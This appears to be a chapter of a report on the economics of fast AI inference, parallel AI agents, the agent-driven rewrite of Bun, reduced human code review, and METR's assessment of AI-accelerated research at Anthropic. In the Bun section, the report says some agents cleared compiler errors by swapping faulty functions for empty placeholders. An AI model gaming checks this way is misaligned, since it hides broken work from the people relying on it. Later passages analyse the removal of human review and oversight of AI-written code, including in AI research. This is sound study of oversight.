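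### Splitting a model across chips

A provider can also gain speed by dividing the weights among several chips, so that each reads only its own part. The researcher Jacob Steinhardt calculated in 2022 that eight times as many chips could run a model four times as fast, so each token would cost only twice as much. If a provider could repeat this indefinitely, very fast service would be cheap. Erdil tried to explain why providers don't offer such a service.

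According to Erdil, the chips have to keep exchanging results. A model consists of layers, or successive stages of calculation, and in a typical design the chips combine their partial results four times in each layer. A model with 80 layers therefore needs 320 exchanges per token. Erdil allows at least 6.8 microseconds for each exchange and another 4 microseconds to start each calculation, which adds up to about 3.5 milliseconds per token. Even if reading and arithmetic took no time, this model could write no more than about 290 tokens a second.

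Each exchange also takes longer when more chips take part, so beyond a certain number, extra chips slow the model down. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, Erdil's full model gives a maximum of 152 tokens a second on 24 H100s. The maximum is 105 on the V100, which Nvidia released five years earlier. Serial speed rose by only 45% over two generations of chips, although Nvidia was by then designing its chips for neural networks.

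Erdil's rule of thumb is that a model's speed falls with the square root of its number of parameters, so a model four times as large runs half as fast. Google's measurements of its PaLM models fit this well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters needed at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token, respectively. So a customer who cares mainly about speed has reason to choose a smaller and usually less capable model, much as trading firms simplified their programs to react sooner.

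### Drafting tokens in advance

Speculative decoding avoids some of this sacrifice. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. Because the draft already exists, the chip can read each weight once and apply it to every drafted token, as it does for a batch of users. The large model keeps the tokens before the first one it rejects and replaces that one with its own. The rejection rule ensures that the text follows the same probability distribution as text the large model generates alone.

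If the large model accepts each token with probability a, a draft of n tokens yields on average

(1 − a^n) / (1 − a)

tokens. Erdil found acceptance rates between 0.7 and 0.9. At a rate of 0.8, a four-token draft yields 2.95 tokens. If the small model needs a tenth of the large model's time for each token, drafting and checking take 1.4 times as long as an ordinary step, and the text arrives 2.1 times as fast. Longer drafts soon stop helping, because at this acceptance rate no draft yields more than five tokens on average. Erdil calculates that the technique roughly doubles the speed of Llama 3.1 405B at a given cost per token. In effect, it turns spare parallel capacity into serial speed.

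### Chips built for speed

Some companies make chips that keep the weights in memory on the chip itself, where they can be read much faster. Groq's chips, for example, can read up to 80 terabytes a second, compared with 3.3 for Nvidia's H100. But each holds only about 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters would need more than 300 of them. Erdil found that Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the best service on Nvidia chips, even though its chips read memory 24 times as fast. His model predicts a gain of about this size, because the chips still take time to exchange data.

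Cerebras makes a processor the size of a dinner plate. It fits far more memory and arithmetic on one piece of silicon, so it needs fewer data exchanges. In February 2026, OpenAI used it to run a small programming model at more than 1,000 tokens a second, according to *OpenAI sidesteps Nvidia with unusually fast coding model on plate-sized chips*. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that a much more capable model, GPT-5.6 Sol, could now run on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times its standard speed. This implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens a second.

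Both figures are maximums that OpenAI reported itself. Diario TI's *OpenAI prueba Ultrafast para ejecutar GPT 5.6 Sol* notes that the company did not explain how to calculate what share of requests reach them or announce a price. Still, if the figures are roughly right, customers no longer have to choose a small model to get very fast answers. OpenAI had agreed in January to add 750 megawatts of such low-latency capacity by 2028, so it evidently expects strong demand for fast answers.

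### What customers pay

A November 2026 price survey by TecAdmin, a website for software administrators, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A fast mode costs $16 and $80 and writes up to 2.5 times as fast. Slower batch processing costs $4 and $20. Anthropic's publication *Claude Fable 5.2* gives the same standard and fast prices.

Fast mode doubles the price per token and produces 2.5 times as many tokens per hour, so an hour of continuous writing costs five times as much. Suppose the model writes 70 tokens a second at standard speed. In an hour it produces 252,000 tokens, which cost $10.08. In fast mode it produces 630,000, which cost $50.40.

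For a customer with a fixed job, the same 252,000 tokens cost $20.16 in fast mode and arrive in 24 minutes. The customer pays an extra $10.08 to save 36 minutes, or $16.80 per hour saved, not counting the higher price of input. That is less than most programmers earn in an hour.

The premium used to be much larger. Anthropic introduced fast mode in February 2026 at six times the standard price (Simon Willison, *Claude*, 2026), with a launch discount to three times the standard price until 16 February. By June, Anthropic's guide for programmers, *Fast mode*, listed fast service on the newer Opus 4.8 at $10 and $50, double the usual price of Opus models. In the table below, the standard prices for Opus 5.5 come from Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), and those for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra come from CloudZero's *GPT-6 pricing*.

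| Model | Standard output price | Fast output price | Rise in hourly spending at 2.5 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | $25 | $150 | 15-fold |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | $50 | $100 | 5-fold |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (November 2026) | $20 | $40 | 5-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | $40 | $80 | 5-fold |

MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Pricing, API Cost, and Rollout* reports that earlier fast modes typically offered 1.5 times the speed for double the price, so Astra's customers get a better deal. Speed can also improve without a higher price. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 writes up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 in standard mode and costs 20% less.

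### Price and cost

These prices don't show what a fast token costs to produce. Vercel resells access to the model, and its page *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)* says that fast mode "allocates more compute per request", which would fit smaller batches. In the batching example, 2.5 times the speed quadrupled the cost. A provider with those costs that charged only double would earn half as much from each hour of chip time as it does from standard service, which would be a poor use of chips while they are scarce. Either the true cost is closer to double, perhaps because of speculative decoding, or the companies accept lower earnings on fast service to keep customers.

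Anthropic's price for fast mode fell from six times the standard price to double in about four months, for the same advertised gain in speed. New chips alone can hardly explain the drop, since Erdil found that a new generation of Nvidia chips raises speed at a given cost by only about 25%. The first price may have served mainly to limit demand while capacity was short, and fast mode still has its own usage limits. Competition may also have pushed the price down, since OpenAI now offers the same 2.5 times the speed at double the price. But two companies running similar models on similar chips might arrive at similar prices anyway.

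Erdil also estimated how much customers value speed. He assumed that the value of a token rises with its speed raised to a power k, and that customers choose the service with the highest value per dollar. The speeds and prices of open models in 2024 fitted a k of about 3. A token that arrives 2.5 times as fast would then be worth nearly 16 times as much, and practically everyone would pay double for it.

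But the developers still sell standard and batch service alongside fast mode. Under Erdil's assumption, a customer gains from paying double only if 2.5^k is greater than 2, so k must be above about 0.76. At the original sixfold price, k had to be above 1.96. Customers who could use fast mode but choose standard speed must therefore value speed far less than Erdil's typical customer. His calculation treats all customers alike, which may be roughly right for people reading answers on a screen but is probably wrong for a company that sorts a million documents overnight.

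### Who pays for speed

When OpenAI announced Ultrafast, it promised to turn speed into "a competitive advantage". It said engineers could find the cause of a failure while a system is still down, a bank could check transactions as they happen, and a shop could answer a question before the shopper gives up. Only some of these uses involve a rival. The shopper may well buy from someone else, but an outage costs even a monopolist money every minute. OpenAI chose these examples to sell the service, and said it was still studying with its first customers where speed helped most.

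One of those customers is the trading firm Jane Street, which is unlikely to use Ultrafast to race other traders to outdated prices. At 750 tokens a second, each token takes 1.3 milliseconds, about 30,000 times as long as the fastest reaction MacKenzie heard of in high-frequency trading. In a comment quoted in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (Help Net Security, 2026), Jane Street's John Crepezzi praises the service for helping software developers work alongside the model.

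The demand for speed seems to come largely from people who are waiting. The November version of Anthropic's *Fast mode* recommends fast service for live debugging, rapid changes to code and tight deadlines, and standard speed for long autonomous tasks and automatic software testing. Omohundro, by contrast, expected the pressure for speed to be greatest once nobody had to wait for a person. An autonomous system may still need speed if it competes with another one, but much of the work customers now give such systems apparently doesn't involve that kind of competition.

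Amdahl's law also limits how much an agent gains from speed, because faster writing doesn't shorten the other steps. Suppose an agent takes an hour to fix a fault in a program, spending half the time writing and half running tests. At 2.5 times the writing speed, it finishes in 42 minutes, and at 14 times, in 32 minutes. However fast it writes, it can't finish in less than 30. If writing takes only six of the 60 minutes, fast mode saves less than four minutes and still doubles the bill for tokens. If a colleague won't look at the result until the next morning, the time saved may be worth nothing.

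According to a separate guide from Anthropic, fast mode mainly speeds up writing and does little to shorten the wait for the first token. A customer who switches it on partway through a conversation also pays the full fast price for all the earlier text, which comes to $8 for 500,000 tokens on Fable 5.2.

### Time to think

A customer can also use speed to get a better answer in the same time. Today's leading models usually write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and each step can build on the one before. In one minute, GPT-5.6 Sol can write about 3,200 tokens at standard speed and 45,000 on Ultrafast.

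According to Anthropic, fast mode uses the same model and produces work of the same quality. A customer with no deadline could get the same long chain of reasoning at standard speed for half the price, so speed adds capability to a single answer only when time is short. With Fable 5.2, fitting 2.5 times as much reasoning into the same time costs up to five times as much.

Anthropic's test results suggest that beyond some point, spending more tokens on a task stops improving a model's results. Its models have an "effort" setting that controls how many tokens they spend. Franzen reports results from FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's changes to real open-source software are good enough to accept. At the High setting, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task and scored about the same as Opus 5.5, which reached 45.5%. At the next setting, Xhigh, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%. At Max,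 it cost $44.70 per task, more than six times as much as at High, but scored lower than at Xhigh. Effort also affects how a model uses its tools, so the results don't isolate the value of reasoning.

The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on the problem. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares models by the expected cost of a correct answer. If an attempt costs one cent and succeeds 5% of the time, a correct answer costs 20 cents on average. A longer attempt that costs ten cents and succeeds 80% of the time brings this down to 12.5 cents. By this measure, models that reason at length were cheapest for complex quantitative problems, although their tokens cost more, and small models were cheapest for basic ones.

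Large models were the most economical for questions that depend on knowledge. More reasoning can't easily supply a fact the model never learned, so a customer who asks such questions is usually better off with a larger model, even though it will probably write more slowly.

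## Running many AI agents at once

Fast mode doubles the price of every token, but a second copy of a model costs the same per token as the first. A customer whose work is easy to divide therefore gets more done for the money by running several agents than by speeding up one. A developer can run far more agents than a customer, because the chips that trained a model can later run a very large number of copies of it.

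### How many copies the training chips can run

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND calculations. Writing one token takes only about 2N, because the model adjusts nothing afterwards. In the time of one training run, the same chips could therefore write

6ND / 2N = 3D

tokens. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20 trillion tokens in 100 days and then spends another 100 days running it on the same chips. They can write 60 trillion tokens, or about 6.9 million a second. If each agent writes 100 tokens a second, that is enough for 69,000 agents.

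In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined millions of copies of a very capable model running on the resources used to train it, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He thought the clusters companies were planning for about 2027 would be large enough for this. A million agents at 100 tokens a second would need about 14 times the capacity in the example.

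The real number of agents is lower. Chips that write text spend much of their time waiting for memory, so they complete fewer useful calculations than in training. The developer also needs chips for paying customers and for the next model. Agents also read far more than they write. In one large programming project, described below, they read 5.9 billion new tokens and wrote 690 million. Reading a new token takes about 2N calculations, the same as writing one. At that ratio, only about a tenth of the calculations produce output, which reduces the 69,000 agents to about 7,000.

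MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the "AI population" could grow 25-fold a year, because each year the compute available for inference increases about 2.5 times and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. At that rate, 7,000 agents would become 175,000 in a year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They claim that AI's cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as people's, which seems to be based on comparing these two rates, since 25-fold growth is an increase of 2,400%, or 600 times 4%.

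The estimate assumes that users are content with models of the same ability. MacAskill and Moorhouse base the tenfold fall on prices: GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and less than three years later a better model cost $0.04. But they also note that people tend to use models close to the best available, whose prices have fallen much more slowly. Anthropic's standard price for Opus output, for example, fell by only a fifth between February and November 2026. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that fewer but smarter workers often achieve more than a larger number of the old ones. That may well be right, but then the growth comes from better models rather than more copies.

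### Attempts, parts and projects

The simplest way to use copies is to give them all the same problem and keep the best answer. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of k independent attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each copy of a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 20 copies solves it is 88%. The copies don't need to coordinate, but someone has to recognise the right answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, from 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues had a model attempt real programming problems and used automatic tests to check the results. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each and 56% with 250. If the model had had a 15.9% chance on every problem, 250 attempts would almost certainly have solved them all, so its chance on many problems must have been close to zero. On tasks without automatic tests, the researchers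 had to choose answers by voting or with a scoring model, and the benefit levelled off after a few hundred attempts.

Copies can also work on different parts of one task. Someone then has to find parts that don't depend on each other, tell every agent what the others are doing, and check the parts and the combined result. Coordination gets harder quickly as agents are added. If every agent exchanges messages with every other, ten agents form 45 pairs and a hundred form 4,950. A lead agent that assigns the work avoids most of these exchanges, but every result then has to pass through it.

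Agents that work on separate projects hardly need to coordinate, though in research they may duplicate each other's findings. People still have to choose the projects and decide whether to accept the results. Anthropic reports in *How Anthropic runs large-scale code migrations with Claude Code* that individual developers used agents to translate ten software packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines of code, into other programming languages within a month.

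### Experiments with teams of agents

In June 2025 Anthropic published *How we built our multi-agent research system*, which describes a system of AI agents that answers questions by searching the web. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 divides the question among agents running a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, which search at the same time. On Anthropic's own test, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent. For example, it found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, while the single agent failed because it searched for them one after another.

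The team used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a single agent used about four times as many, so the team used nearly four times the tokens of the agent it beat. On a separate browsing test, Anthropic found that the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in results. Much of the team's advantage may therefore have come from using more tokens, regardless of how the agents divided the work.

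Yubin Kim and colleagues at Google and MIT removed this difference in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (December 2025) by giving single agents and teams the same tools and token budgets. They tested 180 combinations of models, tasks and team structures. On financial analysis, where agents can examine revenue, costs and market data separately, a team with a coordinator scored 80.9% higher than one agent. On a planning task set in the game Minecraft, where each step determines what is possible next, every kind of team scored 39 to 70% lower than one agent. With a fixed budget, agents that use tokens on messages have fewer left for reasoning.

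Kim and colleagues also found that teams helped little, and sometimes did harm, once a single agent could solve about 45% of a set of tasks. Better models may therefore make teams less useful for today's tasks, although people may respond by setting harder ones.

The Chinese developer Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2.5 model, released in January 2026, to organise a team of agents by itself. The lead agent can start up to 100 others, and the customer pays for the tokens of every agent. Moonshot calls this an "agent swarm". In training, Moonshot measured the longest chain of steps that had to happen in sequence, so the model gained nothing by starting agents that only waited for each other. The swarm raised K2.5's score on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, from 60.6% to 78.4%, and Moonshot reported that it finished tasks up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. If 100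 agents achieved that speed, Amdahl's law implies that about a fifth of the work could not be divided.

### Rewriting Bun

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how AI agents translated Bun, a program that runs JavaScript software, from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026, under Sumner's supervision. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. Zig requires programmers to release memory themselves when it is no longer needed, and mistakes in doing so had caused many leaks and crashes in Bun. Rust prevents most of these mistakes. Anthropic bought the company behind Bun in December 2025 and uses Bun in Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Jarred Sumner created Bun and now works for Anthropic, so he is also describing his employer's product.

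Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude on rules for the translation. Agents then worked out when the program could safely release each piece of data. After a trial on three files, he started on all 1,448. He used about 50 workflows, which are programmed loops that hand tasks to agents. In each loop, one agent wrote code, two looked for faults and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewing agents saw the new code but not the writer's reasoning. At the peak, 64 agents ran at once in 16 loops, so only 16 were writing first versions while the other 48 were reviewing or correcting.

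Two minutes into the first full run, the agents began undoing each other's work, because they shared one folder and some used commands that changed the whole folder. Sumner banned those commands and spread the agents over four copies of the code. They then wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute, none of which worked yet. The compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, found about 16,000 errors. The agents divided these up by section of the program, but some removed errors by replacing the faulty function with an empty placeholder. Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions, and this stopped within a few hours.

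The last stage was running Bun's own test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version just as it had tested the Zig one. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and on 14 May the Rust version passed the suite on all six combinations of operating system and processor.

At Anthropic's public prices, the tokens cost about $165,000. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year. That comes to $55,000 per engineer-year, well below an American software engineer's usual pay. But he would never have stopped other work for a year to do it, so the agents did not replace work that people would otherwise have done. The aim was to reduce crashes, and cheap copies made the project worthwhile without pressure from a rival.

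Together, the agents wrote about 730 tokens a second. If all 64 had run throughout, each would have averaged only about 11. They spent much of their time reading, running tools or waiting for the computer, whose disk sometimes froze for minutes, so writing tokens faster would have done little for this project.

Sumner added a million lines to Bun in 11 days, an average of 64 a minute, which was far more than he could read. He compared much of the new code with the old, but mainly he checked that the reviewing agents were catching faults. When he saw a recurring mistake, he changed the workflow that produced it.

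In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, objects to this kind of assurance. He asks how a test suite that had missed so many bugs in the old code could be trusted to check a million lines that nobody had reviewed. His objection has some force. The translation introduced 19 known faults that had passed every test, and one of its crashes came from an error that the agents had copied from the Zig code. But Anthropic put the new version into Claude Code in June, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) confirmed that his copy of Claude Code contained it. The tests showed that the new program mostly did what the old one did, but not that either was correct.

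After merging the code, Sumner's team put it through 11 rounds of automated security review and fixed the 19 faults. The first stable release, Bun 1.4, followed on 20 August, 109 days after the start. The agents did the first 11 days' work about 33 times as fast as Sumner's engineers would have, but the speedup was much smaller for users who waited for the stable version. The release also contained many new features, and a translation by people would have needed testing too. Two weeks later, Bun 1.4.1 fixed another 202 issues, though some of these may not have come from the rewrite.

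Few projects suit agents as well as this one. The old program defined exactly what the new one had to do, its files gave a natural way to divide the work, and the tests already existed. A team designing a new product has to decide what it should do, and can't use tests to make that decision.

### More code and fewer releases

Most firms depend on people to check new code. A programmer proposes a change in a "pull request", and a colleague reads it before it becomes part of the program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double productivity within a year, as measured by the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

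The company reached its target in the tenth month. But developers who used AI might have become more productive anyway, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI with that of coworkers whose use had not changed in the same month. Their cautious estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. The median pull request nearly doubled in size, so developers did not raise their output by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026.

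| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, because the company also had more active developers, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. Reviewers did not get any faster, and the company kept up by letting more pull requests skip human review. The share that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number without human review rose about ninefold.

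The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, and so did the rate of follow-up repairs. These measures of quality can miss security holes and code that becomes hard to maintain, and at a constant rate, three times as many changes still produce three times as many faults. The company had unlimited AI budgets and much new code, conditions that He and colleagues consider unusually favourable. In its older repositories the gain was only about 12%, too small to distinguish from chance.

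Pull requests are still an early stage of production. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched users of AI tools with similar developers who did not use them. With all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to autonomous agents, developers saved 180% more changes to their code. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install. MIT Sloan reported these results in September 2026 under the title *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

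The gain from AI agents shrinks at almost every step from writing code to releasing software. According to the trade publication IT Brew, agents that work alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65% and releases by 20%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to people, who remain bottlenecks later in the process. If writing code took 36% of the work behind a release, and AI made that part 2.8 times as fast while everything else stayed the same, releases would rise by only 30%.

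The study doesn't measure how much each release is worth. Developers may put more into each one, and open-source programmers on GitHub may behave differently from firms with customers waiting. Still, counting lines of code or tokens will greatly overestimate what many agents add to the economy.

### Removing the human reviewer

Suppose an agent takes ten minutes to write a change and a person takes half an hour to review it. Working day and night, the agent can propose 144 changes a day, but the reviewer can check only 16 in an eight-hour day. A second agent adds nothing unless the firm also hires more reviewers. If the firm stops reviewing, it can accept all 144 changes, nine times as many, and each additional agent adds another 144. This is Omohundro's argument about systems that wait for people, and the advantage of leaving people out grows with the number of copies.

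Some companies have drawn this conclusion. According to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), the software company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Others in the debate insist that a person must remain accountable at every step, or at least decide which code goes into the program.

A firm gains from review only if

d × L > r

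where d is the share of changes in which the reviewer catches a serious fault that nothing else would catch, L is what such a fault would cost the firm, and r is the cost of a review, including the delay. If a review costs $50 and catches a serious fault in one change out of a hundred, it pays as long as a fault would cost more than $5,000. Competition raises r, because customers may leave while a change waits. It does not raise L by the same amount, and L excludes losses that fall on other people. A firm that runs an online shop can lose sales through a faulty payment page, and so has reason to check it. If a fault exposes customers' personal data, the customers bear part of the loss, and the firm may check less than they would want.

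Evidence is mixed on how many more faults slip through. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites figures from Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring software teams and so has a commercial interest in the subject. Teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more pull requests, took 91% longer to review them and had 9% more bugs, though these teams may also have differed in ways other than AI use. But the reversal rate did not rise at the company that He and colleagues studied.

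AI reviewers can replace some of the missing attention, as they did for Bun, but copies of one model may overlook the same things. Suppose 5% of changes contain a fault and an AI reviewer misses 30% of the faults. Two reviewers that err independently miss 9% of the faults, leaving faults in 0.45% of changes. If the second reviewer misses the same faults as the first, 1.5% of changes still contain one. A person is more likely than a second copy to make different mistakes. Review also teaches colleagues how a program works, which matters when something fails and people have to take over, as traders found during the Flash Crash.

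Programmers who build AI systems are giving up some of this oversight too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 completed pull requests per quarter in open-source projects for AI research and development. The share of changes that people reviewed was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for AI-written changes than for others. For developers who run fleets of agents, the share of changes that another person reviewed fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments per thousand lines, even on changes with no detectable AI involvement. The paper interprets this decline as a sign that people are paying less attention, though it could also mean that the code is better.

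## Measured acceleration of AI research at Anthropic

An AI developer can put its own agents to work on its next model. Customers' money then pays for copies that help produce a more capable successor, as the capability premise requires. Anthropic does this on a large scale, but outsiders usually have to rely on the company's own claims about how much it helps. In the autumn of 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, studied the effect using Anthropic's internal records. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

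METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI probably accounted for most of the difference. Both conclusions rest partly on evidence that the public can't see.

### Eleven weeks with internal data

The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, measures of how efficient its algorithms had become, its spending on AI agents, and staff survey results. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. It did not request or receive access to the unreleased models.

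METR relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free tokens that it used mostly to analyse data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

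The full report was about 100 pages long. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Midway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities.

Anthropic said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a sign of competitive pressure, since a firm without rivals would have less reason to hide how it got faster. But removing the information leaves readers relying on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal, as METR concedes.

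### Two years of progress in one

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the assessment covers three recent unreleased models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training ended between July and October 2026. Each is dated from when most employees could first use it, which puts it on the same timeline as the public models.

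After October 2025, scores grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic therefore made about as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader who replotted METR's chart puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

METR also weighed the evidence Anthropic had redacted. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

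The confidence interval covers the uncertainty in each model's score but not the error from the choice of models or the way the index is built, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

Depending on this assumption, the same test results can show either no acceleration or a substantial one. Suppose models solve 50% of a benchmark's tasks at first, 70% a year later and 90% a year after that. If the tasks are spread evenly from easy to hard, the models improved equally in both years. If the tasks' difficulty follows a bell curve, with few very hard tasks, the models improved about 1.4 times as much in the second year as in the first.

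The estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the comparison misleading.

Progress may have moved to a faster trend or jumped only once. The public models alone are consistent with a single jump at the release of Mythos, apparently a much larger model than its predecessors. The unreleased models make a lasting change more plausible, but dprkay found that a combination of the two also fits the data well, with a jump at Mythos and growth 1.63 times as fast as before. If so, part of the 1.9 comes from a jump that Anthropic won't necessarily repeat.

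METR gives other reasons why its estimate may be too high. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated, which makes differences between the best models harder to measure. However, some of Anthropic's growth rates have recently risen further, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

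### How METR attributed the acceleration to AI

METR had not expected a large acceleration. New improvements tend to become harder to find, and progress depends heavily on growing compute, so doubling the pace would probably require some other input to grow sharply. METR therefore looked for that input.

METR first ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, based on internal figures that it is confident settle the question. Anthropic's training compute could have grown throughout the period, but growth at a steady rate would be expected to produce steady gains on the index, so compute could explain faster gains only if its growth had sped up.

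The remaining possible causes of the speed-up were AI assistance, hiring and other changes in how Anthropic does research. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of it came from AI. One researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

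METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026, though other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. The 80% is a subjective judgement based on interviews, surveys and redacted data. METR did not have a comparison group of researchers working without AI, so it could not measure AI's contribution directly.

The 80% is AI's share of the extra speed, not of Anthropic's progress as a whole. At 1.9 times the old pace, the extra is 0.9. Without AI's share of it, Anthropic would still have progressed at 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old pace, so AI made progress 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6, times as fast. The table repeats the calculation for other estimates of the acceleration, using 80% as AI's share in each case and leaving out any help that AI was already giving before October 2025.

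| Total acceleration | Pace without AI's share | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest alternative) | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| 2.9 (highest alternative) | 1.38 | 2.10 |

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who offer a different explanation. They find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, and leave open how much came from AI.

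This does not necessarily contradict METR, which ruled out only one input, training compute. Anthropic could also have spent more on staff, experiments or running agents. If it spends more on agents and they speed up its research, the gain comes from both spending and AI. The forecast is that competition will make AI more capable in this way, so separating the two contributions matters less for the forecast.

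METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. METR was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Staff told METR that AI mostly assists people and rarely contributes to research on its own. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although some researchers described early signs of such contributions.

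### Twelve times as productive

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than METR measured. In informal Slack polls, they voted with emoji reactions on how much faster AI made their work. The average answer for the most capable internal model in October was about 12 times, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as a gain for the whole company. A researcher who can program an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait for a training run, and the experiment may fail.

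Amdahl's law shows how both figures could be right. Suppose staff's own work takes up 55% of the time between one improvement to a model and the next, and waiting for computers takes up the rest. If AI makes the staff's part 12 times as fast, improvements arrive

1 / (0.45 + 0.55/12) ≈ 2

times as often. At the earlier sixfold gain, the result would have been about 1.8. Doubling everyone's productivity from six to twelve times would therefore have raised the company's pace by only about a tenth. The 55% is chosen to make the figures match, and nobody outside Anthropic knows the real share.

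People may also misjudge how much AI helps them. An earlier Anthropic system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, reported a median twofold gain among heavy users and a mean gain of more than threefold. The forum user wunan doubted these figures because people in an earlier METR study had overestimated how much AI sped up their work.

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research, citing a survey of how staff used them. In May, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence.

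Measuring productivity by counting code has similar problems. In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain. The studies of programmers outside Anthropic also found that much more code led to only a few more finished releases.

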